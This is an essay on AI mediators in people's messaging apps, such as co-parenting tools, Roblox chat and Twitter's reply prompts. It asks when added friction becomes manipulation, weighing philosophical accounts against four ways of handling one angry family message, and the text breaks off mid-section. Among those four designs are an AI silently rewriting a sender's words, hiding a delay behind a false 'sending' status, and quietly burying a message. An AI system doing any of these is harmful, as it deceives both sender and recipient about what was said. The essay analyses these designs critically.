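# When AI-imposed friction in conversations becomes manipulation

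## What does an AI do when it puts friction into a conversation?

An AI mediator is a system that acts on messages between people by prompting the sender to reconsider, rewording the text, delaying it, or ranking it higher or lower on the recipient's screen. Such systems run in messaging apps for separated parents, in online game chat and on social networks. The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, usually wants to protect people from insults, quarrels or false news. Many of these systems use friction, which is time, effort or attention deliberately added to an action that would otherwise be immediate. For example, an angry message that normally takes one tap to send might require a moment's reading and a second tap, or a ten-minute wait.

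Interventions like these change what people say to each other, sometimes without their knowledge. The ethical question is when an intervention respects the agency of the people in the conversation and when it manipulates them.

### What a mediator can change

Communication researchers call part of this field AI-mediated communication. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as the work of a software agent "on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" in pursuit of some interpersonal goal. Gmail's suggested replies are one example in the paper. Two of the dimensions the paper uses to classify such tools are relevant here. Autonomy is how far the AI can act on messages without the sender's supervision, and role orientation is whether it works for the sender or the receiver. The paper excludes newsfeed ranking and email filters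 because a definition that included them would be too broad to guide research.

An inquiry into manipulation cannot leave out changes to how messages are displayed, because moving a message down the screen can keep it from its reader as surely as rewriting can weaken it. The phrase "on behalf of a communicator" also implies that we already know whom the AI serves. That is often disputed, since a platform that slows an angry message may be serving the sender, the recipient or itself.

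An AI mediator can alter a message's tone, timing or visibility. Most current products work on tone. According to AppClose's *How do I use Co-Parent Assist while messaging*, a help page for separated parents that was online in June 2026, the software analyses a message when the parent taps Send and shows a warning screen if it detects something potentially harmful. The parent can then send the original, edit it, or request a safer version. OurFamilyWizard, a rival service, describes two similar tools in *ToneMeter & Writing Assistant*. One flags tense language, and the other suggests calmer wording. Only the writer sees the flag, and the writer can ignore both tools.

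In March 2026, the games platform Roblox began rewriting players' messages rather than suggesting changes. According to Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026), its software automatically replaces profanity in game chat, so that "Hurry tf up!" might arrive as "Hurry up!", and notifies everyone in the chat of the change.

Timing is the second thing a mediator can alter. In *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, the legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch describe a delay before a social media post goes up as one of the simplest forms of friction. They want regulation to encourage more friction because they think the drive to remove every obstacle has hidden social harms. Changes to visibility are less obvious to the people affected. A platform can hide a message by default, or rank it lower, without deleting it. The wording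 and sending time stay the same, but the message is less likely to be read.

### Friction, nudges and sludge

Friction differs from deletion and blocking because it leaves the action possible. When Roblox's filter replaces a sentence with hash marks, the sentence does not get through, even if the player is willing to wait. Friction also differs from advice, which gives people something to think about but adds no step they must take. AppClose offers both advice and friction. When its automatic check is off, a parent who wants an opinion can tap a button to get one, which is advice. When the check is on, any warning appears after the parent taps send and before the message goes out, which makes it friction even if the wording is identical.

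Friction doesn't always make people think. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots, one of which showed its answer only while the user held down four keys at once. All six increased workload and the time a task took. The constraint supported people's involvement when it kept them busy with the task, and got in the way when they spent their effort on meeting the interface's requirements. The study didn't involve conversations between people, but the distinction applies to them too. A notice that makes a sender reread an insult directs their effort to the message, whereas a spinning icon only makes them wait.

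The term *nudge*, from behavioural economics, comes up constantly in this debate. It means a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without removing options or changing their incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, required that a nudge be easy to avoid and leave people better off by their own judgement. A warning that a sender can dismiss with one tap fits this description. A delay that the sender doesn't know about fits poorly, because the sender has no chance to avoid it.

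*Sludge* is a related, pejorative term with a less settled definition. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, describes it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", with paperwork as the typical case. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, calls it "nudging for evil". The two accounts differ on friction that does people good. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, points out that Sunstein's later book allows for beneficial sludge, such as an obstacle that stops someone from acting on an impulse they would regret, whereas Thaler would probably call the same obstacle a nudge. Shahab and Lades (2024), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, avoid the problem by reserving the word for friction that makes good decisions harder.

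For messages between people, sludge is best defined narrowly, as friction that makes an action harder than necessary in order to discourage it. By this definition, a single "are you sure?" before someone sends an insult is not sludge, but five in a row would be, even if the operator meant well.

### What sets off an intervention

Operators can't have staff read every message, so they need software to pick out the ones that call for intervention. The usual tool is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to score how likely each message is to be hostile, say from 0 to 1. If the operator sets a threshold of 0.8, a message that scores 0.86 triggers the intervention and one that scores 0.74 does not.

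Every threshold produces errors. A false positive is a harmless message that the system flags as hostile or false, and a false negative is a hostile one that it misses. Because most messages are harmless, false positives can outnumber correct flags even when the classifier is good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages in a family chat are insulting, and that the classifier catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. It then raises 49 false alarms and 18 correct ones, so nearly three in four interventions interrupt somebody who did nothing wrong. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to five but let eight insults through. The balance between the two kinds of error is a judgement that the operator makes, and users seldom learn what it is.

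Roblox uses small, fast models for most chat and passes a message to a very large model only when the small ones are uncertain, because very large models are too slow for live conversation and their mistakes often add false positives. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a research chat application for couples that doesn't use a numerical score. It holds each outgoing message while a language model checks it against a written definition of verbal aggression. If the model finds none, the message is sent at once. If it finds some, a pop-up appears, and the writer can accept a suggested revision, change it, or press "skip". The threshold is set by the wording of the definition, which covers personal judgements, labels, accusations and commands, and read literally could count "ring the doctor today" as aggression.

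### Ana's message

Ana looks after her mother. Her brother Ben lives elsewhere and has not been in touch. One evening she writes to him in the family chat: "You're a selfish coward. Mum fell on Tuesday and you couldn't even ring." The chat runs through an AI mediator whose operator wants to help both of them. The mediator's classifier scores the message well above the threshold. The operator could have designed the mediator to handle the message in any of four ways.

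- In the open prompt, the app shows Ana a notice that her message may hurt Ben. She can wait, edit it, or send it as it stands.
- In the disguised delay, the app holds the message for ten minutes, to let tempers cool, while Ana's screen shows "sending".
- In the silent rewrite, Ben receives "Mum fell on Tuesday, and I was upset not to hear from you." Ana's screen still shows the words she typed.
- In the unannounced demotion, Ben gets the message word for word, but it triggers no notification and sits low in the chat, where he may find it tomorrow or not at all. Nothing on Ana's screen tells her so.

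The open prompt is close to what AppClose offers. The main difference between the silent rewrite and Roblox's rephrasing is that Roblox notifies the whole chat. The silent rewrite is not strictly friction, because it takes no time or effort from Ana. It belongs in the comparison because an operator could use it with the same aim.

Tomalin (2023), in *Rethinking online friction in the information society*, sorted online friction into types such as elective and non-elective, impeding and distracting. *Security Authentication as Protective Friction* (2026) applies similar labels to identity checks on government credit platforms. These checks are mandatory, known to users, deliberately designed, and protective, and they block access until the user completes them. Ana's disguised ten-minute hold fits this description except that she does not know about it. Few people think a login code manipulates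 them, so if the hold does manipulate Ana, the concealment must be a large part of the reason.

Concealment can also make a mistake more harmful. If Ana had written only that their mother fell on Tuesday, and the classifier had flagged the message anyway, the open prompt would have required one extra tap and caused some irritation. With the unannounced demotion, Ben might have missed the news, and Ana would have taken his silence for indifference.

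### Whom the mediator serves

Ana and Ben may want different things. Ana may want Ben to feel how angry she is, and may think a polite version lets him off. Ben may prefer not to read insults at the end of a working day, or he may want to know how bad things have become between them, which the silent rewrite conceals. The two interventions also differ in their target, the person whose behaviour or state of mind they are meant to change. The open prompt works only on Ana, while the silent rewrite works on Ben's state of mind and leaves Ana with a false belief about what he read.

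BestInterest, an app already on the market for parents in bitter separations, is designed to help the recipient of a message. Its advertising in May 2026 said that it filters and neutralises emotionally charged messages before its user sees them, and that the other parent need not use the app. *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*, Karen Covy's summary of a podcast episode with the app's founder, describes the feature as a rewrite into a neutral "mediator voice" that strips out personal attacks. People harassed by a former partner can choose this protection for themselves, but the former partner has no say in it. If Ben had installed such a filter, he would know that he was reading softened text, though Ana might not. In the silent rewrite, the operator hides the change from both of them.

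An AI that suggests messages can affect a whole group, depending on whose views it takes into account. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 people discuss divisive political topics in small online groups that they could leave and join as they liked. Some received suggested messages built around their own stance, and others received suggestions that also drew on the views of the rest of the group. Sorting into like-minded groups fell significantly when the suggestions included the group's views, but stayed largely unchanged when they were built around the participant's own stance. Participants could ignore the suggestions, and many used few or none. So even optional suggestions can change who keeps talking to whom, though no single participant asked for that change.

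### Does it work, is it manipulation, is it justified?

Operators and researchers find out what an intervention does mainly through randomised field experiments. The operator of a live service randomly assigns users to two groups, shows the prompt to only one, and compares what the groups send. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, the prompt caused any difference larger than chance would produce. Twitter tested its prompt for offensive replies this way.

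Studies often report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. The nine people Chan and colleagues interviewed before building their system had an average age of 26.33, with a standard deviation of 5.32, so a typical interviewee was very roughly five years older or younger than the average. Standard deviations can also express the size of an effect. A prompt that lowers hostility by 0.2 standard deviations lowers it by a fifth of the usual spread, which for the interviewees' ages would be about one year.

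The size of a prompt's effect doesn't settle whether the prompt is ethical. It may work because it gave Ana a reason to reconsider, or because it wore her down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* divides the ethical issue into two questions. The identification question is what distinguishes manipulation from other kinds of influence. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always immoral and, if not, what makes it immoral when it is.

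Whether friction is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions, but people who argue about AI mediators tend to conflate them. Someone who thinks the disguised delay did Ana good will resist calling it manipulation, and someone who has called it manipulation will think that settles whether it was wrong. If Ana's message had been a threat that could have driven Ben to harm himself, a hidden ten-minute hold might have been manipulative and still the right thing to do. Conversely, if the open prompt interrupts Ana whenever she reports bad news bluntly, because the classifier scores bluntness as hostility, the operator should switch it off even though it may manipulate nobody.

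## What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on a definition. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello when he plants a handkerchief to convince him that his wife is unfaithful. A mother manipulates her grown-up son when she guilt-trips him into cancelling a holiday. Most philosophers also distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and from coercion, which leaves them only one reasonable option. They disagree about what makes an influence between these two manipulative.

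Philosophers usually test definitions of manipulation against cases. One proposes conditions that an influence must meet to count as manipulation, and critics look for an innocent influence that meets them or a manipulative one that doesn't. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, warn that intuitions about such cases may be peculiar to philosophers in rich Western countries, so a single counterexample is rarely decisive. They also discuss the philosopher Allen Wood's argument for keeping moral judgement out of the definition. If "manipulative" already meant "wrong", calling a practice manipulative would not explain what was wrong with it.

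Most definitions assume that somebody intends the influence. Graff (2025) objects in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that many cases of algorithmic curation involve no such intention. This objection doesn't apply to Ana's case, because the operator chose each of the four designs to change what happens between her and Ben.

### Influence that bypasses or impairs reason

According to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Many later writers say more specifically that a manipulator must either bypass or subvert the target's capacity to reason. The clearest example of bypassing is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers go out and buy a drink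 without thinking about it.

Few real influences bypass a person's reasoning. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at every rally to win over religious conservatives. He manipulates these voters without bypassing their reasoning, since the tactic depends on them inferring that a man who shares their faith deserves their vote.

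If bypassing reason means any influence other than argument, the definition covers far too much. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) points out that people smile at a clerk to get better service and dress well for a job interview, and normally nobody would accuse them of manipulation, though they offer no argument. He also observes that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark, depending on how the speaker delivers it. Since delivery is not an argument either, the definition would make all speech manipulative, including Ana's message, with its angry tone.

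The remaining candidate is subverting reason, and Gorin tests three versions of it, each broader than the last. In the narrowest, the manipulator creates a state of mind that stops the target from reasoning properly. For example, someone who wants to miss a play might stir up a friend's compulsive worry about the stove on the way to the theatre, so that the friend turns back. But a manipulator can also exploit a weakness that is already there. Gorin describes a doctor who wants an elderly patient to refuse an expensive treatment. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 per cent do, because he knows the first wording will put her off. The doctor manipulates her without creating the state of mind that the narrowest version requires.

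A wider version covers the doctor by counting any process that keeps reason from serving its function, which is to help people achieve their own ends. Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who believes that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best available arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. His reasoning worked as it should, given what he believed.

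Perhaps reasoning works properly only when it leads people to do what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe. By that standard, Jacques's reasoning failed, because he had no good reason to die. Gorin challenges this widest version with the example of a man who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months' time. Until then, he earns his victim's trust by giving sensible advice and making true, checkable statements. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The victim has believed only what was true and acted only on good advice, but would reasonably feel manipulated after reading the man's diary.

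Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others with good reasons and sound arguments. His own definition, which Cohen sets out and criticises, therefore concerns how the manipulator treats reasons. A person manipulates another by deliberately influencing them to do something, without coercion, if any of these conditions holds:

- The influencer believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do it.
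- The influencer believes that the target has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by that reason.
- The target's reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless leads the target to act on a different one.
- The influencer uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as framing effects or mood-setting music.

Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder meets the last condition. He also thinks that ulterior motives matter only in some conversations. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He tells her truthfully that she would meet useful people there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is attracted to. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation, because Dina asked and got good advice. But if David seeks Dina out to tell her the same thing, knowing that she is attracted to him, Cohen thinks he is manipulating her. The definition doesn't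 explain why it matters who started the conversation. AppClose's messages differ in the same way, since users request its advice but receive its warnings automatically. If Cohen is right, an operator's hidden motives matter more in the warnings, even when the wording is the same.

Two other philosophers keep the link with reason but require the influence to worsen the target's thinking. Jason Hanna, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of nonrational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". This excludes the smile and the smart suit, at least when they mislead nobody. Massimo Renzo (2025) defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. On his view, manipulators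 exploit the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it, which fits the candidate who quotes Scripture.

People have several kinds of reasons, and neither definition settles which kind matters. Ana has a prudential reason to stay on good terms with her brother, and she may have a moral reason to tell him bluntly that he has neglected their mother. An intervention that helps her respond to one of these reasons could make her respond less well to the other.

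### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. The defining feature is covertness, which means that the target isn't consciously aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. An influence that the target overlooks but would notice after a moment's thought is not covert.

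This explains why manipulation feels different from coercion. People who give in to a threat know why they did it and resent the threat, whereas people who discover they were manipulated realise they had misunderstood their own behaviour, and they feel played. The definition works well for framing effects and for lies, which Susser and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation. It also divides nudges sensibly. They regard nutrition labels as innocent because labels openly encourage people to slow down and think. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative because it is meant to work without customers noticing.

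Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the pressure nor the purpose. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases somebody tries and fails to hide a strategy. Once the target notices the influence, they say, it becomes one more thing to take into account.

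The reply fits some guilt trips, such as a parent's heavy sigh followed by "no, no, you go and enjoy yourself", but not nagging, which works only if the other person notices it. The philosopher Radim Belohrad has proposed that the manipulator hides an intention rather than the influence itself, but the nagging teenager's intention is obvious too. If nagging is manipulation, as most parents would say, then secrecy is only one of the ways to manipulate.

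### Trickery into faulty states of mind

In Robert Noggle's 1996 account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the decision. He defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions "fall short of these ideals" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways, leaving him with a false belief, groundless jealousy and an obsession with a handkerchief. On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that targets beliefs.

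In Claudia Mills's 1995 account, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Anne Barnhill's account requires that the influence be direct and that it make the target fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically, or probably in the circumstances, against the target's own interests.

Trickery accounts handle honest appeals to emotion better than the bypass view does. A photograph of a diseased lung frightens smokers without giving them an argument, but some fear of smoking is appropriate, so the photograph brings their emotions closer to the ideal. Noggle distinguishes honest appeals from manipulative ones by asking, "Is the influencer trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making situation?" Cohen, who quotes this question, thinks the trickery view may be the most compelling in the literature.

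Its supporters disagree about whose standards count. Noggle and Mills ask whether the influencer regards the state of mind as faulty, while Hanna requires it to be faulty in fact. The difference matters when an operator means well but is wrong. Suppose an operator sincerely believes that anger never helps a family and designs its app to calm people down, including those who have every right to be angry. On Noggle's view, the operator has tricked nobody, because it was trying to improve their emotions, but on Hanna's view it may have tricked people.

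Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives three kinds of counterexample. The first is pressure. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He manipulates her, but he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. The second is exploiting sound reasoning. A politician who doesn't care about the environment gives voters excellent arguments for protecting it, only to win office. The third is the well-meant nudge. A school cafeteria manager puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, because he wants them to eat well.

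Both the cafeteria manager and the operator of an AI mediator want to benefit the people they influence. Gorin similarly objects that Noggle overlooks manipulators who try to produce behaviour they think is well supported by reasons. A defender of the trickery account could reply that good thinking is itself an ideal, and that a pupil who takes an apple because it was nearest falls short of it. Klenk answers that the manager accepts thoughtless choices as a side effect but doesn't aim at them. He concludes that manipulators are careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the target, rather than intent on misleading.

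### Pressure short of coercion

In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, and Faden, Beauchamp and King classed such cases as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this account as a scale on which persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the maximum, and manipulation falls in the middle. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver drew the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

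The pressure account explains the cases that the hidden-influence and trickery accounts cannot. The nagging teenager applies pressure by making refusal tiresome, and Mark does so by making it frightening. The account does not explain Iago's manipulation of Othello, because Iago doesn't pressure him to do anything. Most supporters of the account accept this, since they hold that pressure is enough to make an influence manipulative but that manipulation can also take other forms.

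Pressure may not always be enough to make an influence manipulative. A woman who tells her brother that she would be very hurt if he missed her wedding puts pressure on him, but she does it by telling him something true that he ought to consider. Similarly, Cohen thinks that people who let others see their suffering to win some sympathy are often not being manipulative. One possible answer is Kligman and Culver's account, on which an influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying mainly to convince the other person in good faith and instead tries to engineer agreement by working on that person's motives. This seems right about the wedding, but it makes the amount of pressure matter less than whether the pressure replaces good-faith persuasion.

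### One definition for trickery and pressure

Some manipulation looks like trickery and some looks like pressure, so a definition could allow for both. In 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, Joel Rudinow first defined manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that his final definition therefore has two branches, deception and "playing upon a supposed weakness".

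Rudinow's definition covers both Iago and the nagging teenager, provided the teenager is counting on a tired parent to give in. It fits Gorin's man with the two-month plan less clearly, because everything he says is true and trusting a reliable adviser isn't a weakness. Rudinow could reply that the man deceives his victim about why he is being so helpful. The more common objection is that the definition just joins deception and playing on weakness with an "or". If the two have nothing in common, it is unclear why both are manipulation.

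Noggle's *Mistake Account*, published in 2025, proposes that trickery and pressure both work by getting someone to make a mistake, and he now defines manipulation as influence that works this way. In trickery the mistake is a faulty state of mind, and in pressure it is an akratic choice, which means acting against one's own better judgement. A parent makes this second kind of mistake by buying the phone to get some peace while still believing that the teenager shouldn't have it.

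The Mistake Account is weakest in claiming that pressure always works this way. Carola may think it over and decide that eating a bad lunch is better than risking an injury to her husband. She would then be acting on her best judgement, yet Mark would still have manipulated her. Noggle could say that the threat was coercion rather than manipulation, or that Carola is wrong to reward such behaviour. Neither answer is obviously correct, and if both fail, the Mistake Account has the same gap as the trickery account it was meant to repair.

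### Doing without a strict definition

Fifty years of counterexamples have led some philosophers to doubt that a strict definition exists. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is either necessary or sufficient. In a book published in 2025, Cohen develops a similar view and treats manipulation as a cluster concept. An influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles the clearest examples. Behind the resemblance he sees a metaphor, that of operating a person as if they were a mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that he thinks make the metaphor apt:

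- The influencer intends to treat the target in this mechanical way.
- The influence works by getting into the target's head.
- It exploits the target's psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
- It has effects that the target does not want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Most of these features come in degrees, so on Cohen's view no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence. That explains why people are unsure whether flattery and charm are manipulative. But Jongepier and Klenk point out that if manipulative acts share no necessary feature, there can be no single moral reason against all of them. They don't think this makes the concept useless. They adapt a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, who notes that geologists study mountains even though nobody can define exactly what counts as one.

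Sunstein also doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept. He wants a legal right against some forms of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that. The working definition in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice", which covers much of both trickery and covert influence. Gorin's patient deceiver is a hard case for it, because he outwardly respects his victim's powers of reflection. Sunstein could say that a man who informs someone's judgement in order to exploit it later does not respect it. But that answer depends on what "respect" means, and two reasonable people could apply the definition to the same prompt and disagree.

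Barnhill recommends spending less time on the boundary. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise her advice in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, we should work out what concern people are expressing when they call an influence manipulative, then ask whether and why that form of influence is a problem. If Ana complained about the disguised delay, her concern would probably be that the app gave her false information about her own message, and she could say so without a theory of manipulation. The advice is less helpful to someone who has to apply a rule that bans manipulation by name and so needs to know what the word covers.

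### The argument that some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative because every choice has to be framed somehow. A surgeon must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she mentions both, one has to come first. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a chat app has to put one message above another.

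The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this argument with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones uses the crowding to bump him out of the door just as it closes, so that he will be late. The rival would have been bumped anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones for bumping him on purpose. Likewise, deliberately using nonrational influence on people isn't legitimate just because they can't escape all such influence.

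The example refutes the argument, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is always manipulative. Jones did wrong mainly because he made a man miss his interview. If he had used the same crush to push a child clear of the closing door, nobody would have complained. Even though some frame is unavoidable, whether the chosen one is manipulative depends on what it does and how it does it.

The argument does little to help the operator in the case of Ana's message. Every message takes a moment to arrive, but no app has to hold one for ten minutes while showing a false status, or change a sender's words. Only the unannounced demotion involves something unavoidable, because messages must appear in some order. Even there, a family chat has an obvious default, which is to show messages as they arrive and notify people of each one, and the operator has departed from it. The argument has more force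 on a social network that ranks thousands of posts, where there may be no comparable default.

### The four versions of Ana's message

The table applies each account to the four ways of handling Ana's message. "If" means the verdict depends on details of the design or on the operator's motives. Barnhill's advice has no row because it replaces the verdict with a different question.

| Account | Open prompt | Disguised delay | Silent rewrite | Unannounced demotion |
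|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired reasoning (Hanna, Renzo) | No | Disputed | Yes | If Ben is meant to miss something he should act on |
| Failure to track reasons (Gorin) | If the real motive is a different one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery (Noggle 1996, Mills, Barnhill) | If it exaggerates | Yes, though perhaps not for Barnhill | Yes | Depends on whose standards count |
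| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | If it shames or nags | No | No | No |
| Deception or weakness (Rudinow) | If it plays on a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake Account (Noggle 2025) | If it exaggerates or wears Ana down | Yes | Yes | Depends on whose standards count |
| Cluster concept (Cohen) | Slight resemblance | Strong resemblance | Very strong resemblance | Strong resemblance |
| Disrespect for reflective choice (Sunstein) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

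**The open prompt.** Ana can see the notice and knows what it is for, so it isn't hidden influence. Susser and colleagues would probably class it with nutrition labels. But an open influence can still pressure or shame someone, depending on its wording. "This message may hurt Ben" gives Ana a fact to consider, while "Is this how you treat your own brother?" makes sending the message feel like admitting that she treats him badly. On the pressure account, the second notice could be manipulative because it makes her feel bad about going ahead.

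On the trickery account, whether shaming someone is manipulative depends on whether the shame is deserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when what they plan to do is seriously immoral. Ana has called her brother a selfish coward, so a twinge of regret would be fitting. But she is the one looking after their mother, so it would not be fitting for her to feel like a bad sister. An operator who knew this and tried to make her feel that way anyway would be tricking her.

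If the app showed Ana five notices in a row, she might give up while still believing that Ben needed to hear what she had to say. On the Mistake Account, the app has then manipulated her into an akratic choice, one that goes against her own judgment. Rudinow would also call this manipulation if the operator was counting on her being tired. Because Gorin's definition includes a condition about motives, it counts even a gentle notice as manipulation if the operator shows it only because advertisers dislike quarrels. This holds even if the operator agrees that Ana has good reason to reconsider. Cohen's criticism has some force here, since nearly every company has commercial motives, and a definition that condemns them all can't distinguish the worrying companies from the rest.

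**The disguised delay.** The operator hopes that in ten minutes Ana will have calmed down enough not to send something worse. The hold limits what she can do, because her message can't reach Ben during that time, and on Raz's distinction interfering with someone's options is closer to coercion than to manipulation. The word "sending" affects how she decides. It leads her to think the connection is slow, so she sees no reason to ring Ben instead or to object to the hold. Because of that false belief, the delay is manipulation on the hidden-influence, trickery, Rudinow and Mistake accounts. The same objection wouldn't apply on any of them if the screen said "We'll send this in ten minutes" and offered a button to send it at once.

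Accounts on which manipulation must make the target reason worse are harder to apply. Ana probably thinks more clearly when she is calm, so the operator can say that her deliberation improved. A critic can answer that she was deliberating about a situation that didn't exist. Hanna and Renzo give no method for weighing one effect against the other, so the table lists the case as "disputed". Barnhill's definition requires that the faulty state of mind typically or probably harm the target's interests, so it might not cover this case if ten minutes of false belief usually spare people a family rift.

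The silent rewrite deceives both Ben and Ana. Ben believes that Ana wrote "I was upset not to hear from you", and Ana believes that Ben has read "You're a selfish coward." Suppose he replies, "Sorry, I'll ring Mum tonight." Ana takes this as a remarkably patient answer to an insult he never saw. Both are now forming views of each other based on mistaken beliefs about what was said.

The operator's best defence is that the rewrite keeps the most important fact, that their mother fell. If Ben rings her, he does the right thing for the right reason, so on Renzo's definition his response to the fall is sound. But his response to Ana isn't, because he has reason to know that his sister is furious, and the operator changed the words precisely so that he wouldn't find out. The pressure account is the only one on which the rewrite isn't manipulative, since nobody presses Ben or Ana to do anything.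 The same is true of the delay and the demotion. Most supporters of the pressure account say that manipulation can take other forms too, so this result doesn't conflict with the other accounts.

In the unannounced demotion, Ben can read every word Ana wrote if he finds her message, but the operator has put it where he is unlikely to look. This influences his attention, much as a cafeteria does by placing healthy food at eye level, except that here the operator has moved something out of sight. Susser and colleagues called the cafeteria arrangement plausibly manipulative, and the same reasoning applies to the demotion. On Rudinow's account, the operator plays on a common weakness, people's tendency to read what their phones notify them about. The operator also lets Ana go on assuming that her message reached Ben in the usual way.

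The trickery and Mistake accounts disagree about whose standards count. An operator that thinks an insulting message doesn't deserve Ben's attention is directing his attention correctly by its own standards, so on Noggle's 1996 view this isn't trickery. But by any objective standard, the news of his mother's fall that came with the insult deserved his attention more than whatever the app showed him instead. Renzo's definition raises a similar issue about intention. If the operator wanted only to spare Ben an insult and gave no thought to the news, it didn't intend him to fall short, even though he did.

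Cohen counts departure from what people expect as one feature of manipulation, which explains why demotion can seem more sinister in one place than in another. Many users of social networks know that software ranks their posts, whereas members of a family chat expect their messages to arrive and trigger a notification. Demotion in Ana's family chat therefore resembles the clearest cases of manipulation more closely than the same demotion on a social network.

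### What the accounts agree on

The silent rewrite is manipulative under every account that includes manipulation by deception. A single, accurate notice that Ana can dismiss with one tap is not manipulative under any account, if it doesn't shame her and the operator shows it for the reason it appears to. Nearly all the disagreement is about influences between these two, and it is mostly about whether open pressure can be manipulative, whose standards decide that a state of mind is faulty, and how much the operator's motives matter.

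The accounts also agree that manipulation depends on how an influence works rather than on how much it changes. Ben might receive the same gentler message after the open prompt as after the silent rewrite, but Ana would have chosen the wording only after the prompt. After the rewrite, he would be reading the operator's wording under her name.

Manipulation generally remains manipulation even when it helps the person. Barnhill's clause about self-interest is a partial exception, but Gorin, Klenk, and Susser and colleagues all describe well-meant influences that they consider manipulative. Susser and colleagues add that the cafeteria's arrangement might still be justified if the benefit is large enough. So if an operator proves that its hidden delay has prevented many family quarrels, it has given a reason for using the delay, but it has not shown that it respects the people whose messages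 it holds.

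## Do prompts to pause and reword change what people send?

The open prompt raises the fewest objections of the four ways of handling Ana's message. It is a pause prompt, a notice that asks the sender to reconsider before a message goes out but still lets them send it. Several large platforms have used pause prompts, and the most detailed evidence of how people respond to them comes from a randomised experiment on Twitter in 2021.

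### The Twitter experiment

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a six-week test that began in February 2021. Twitter funded the work and employed all three researchers at the time. They wanted to reach people in a "hot state", angry enough to post something they would later regret.

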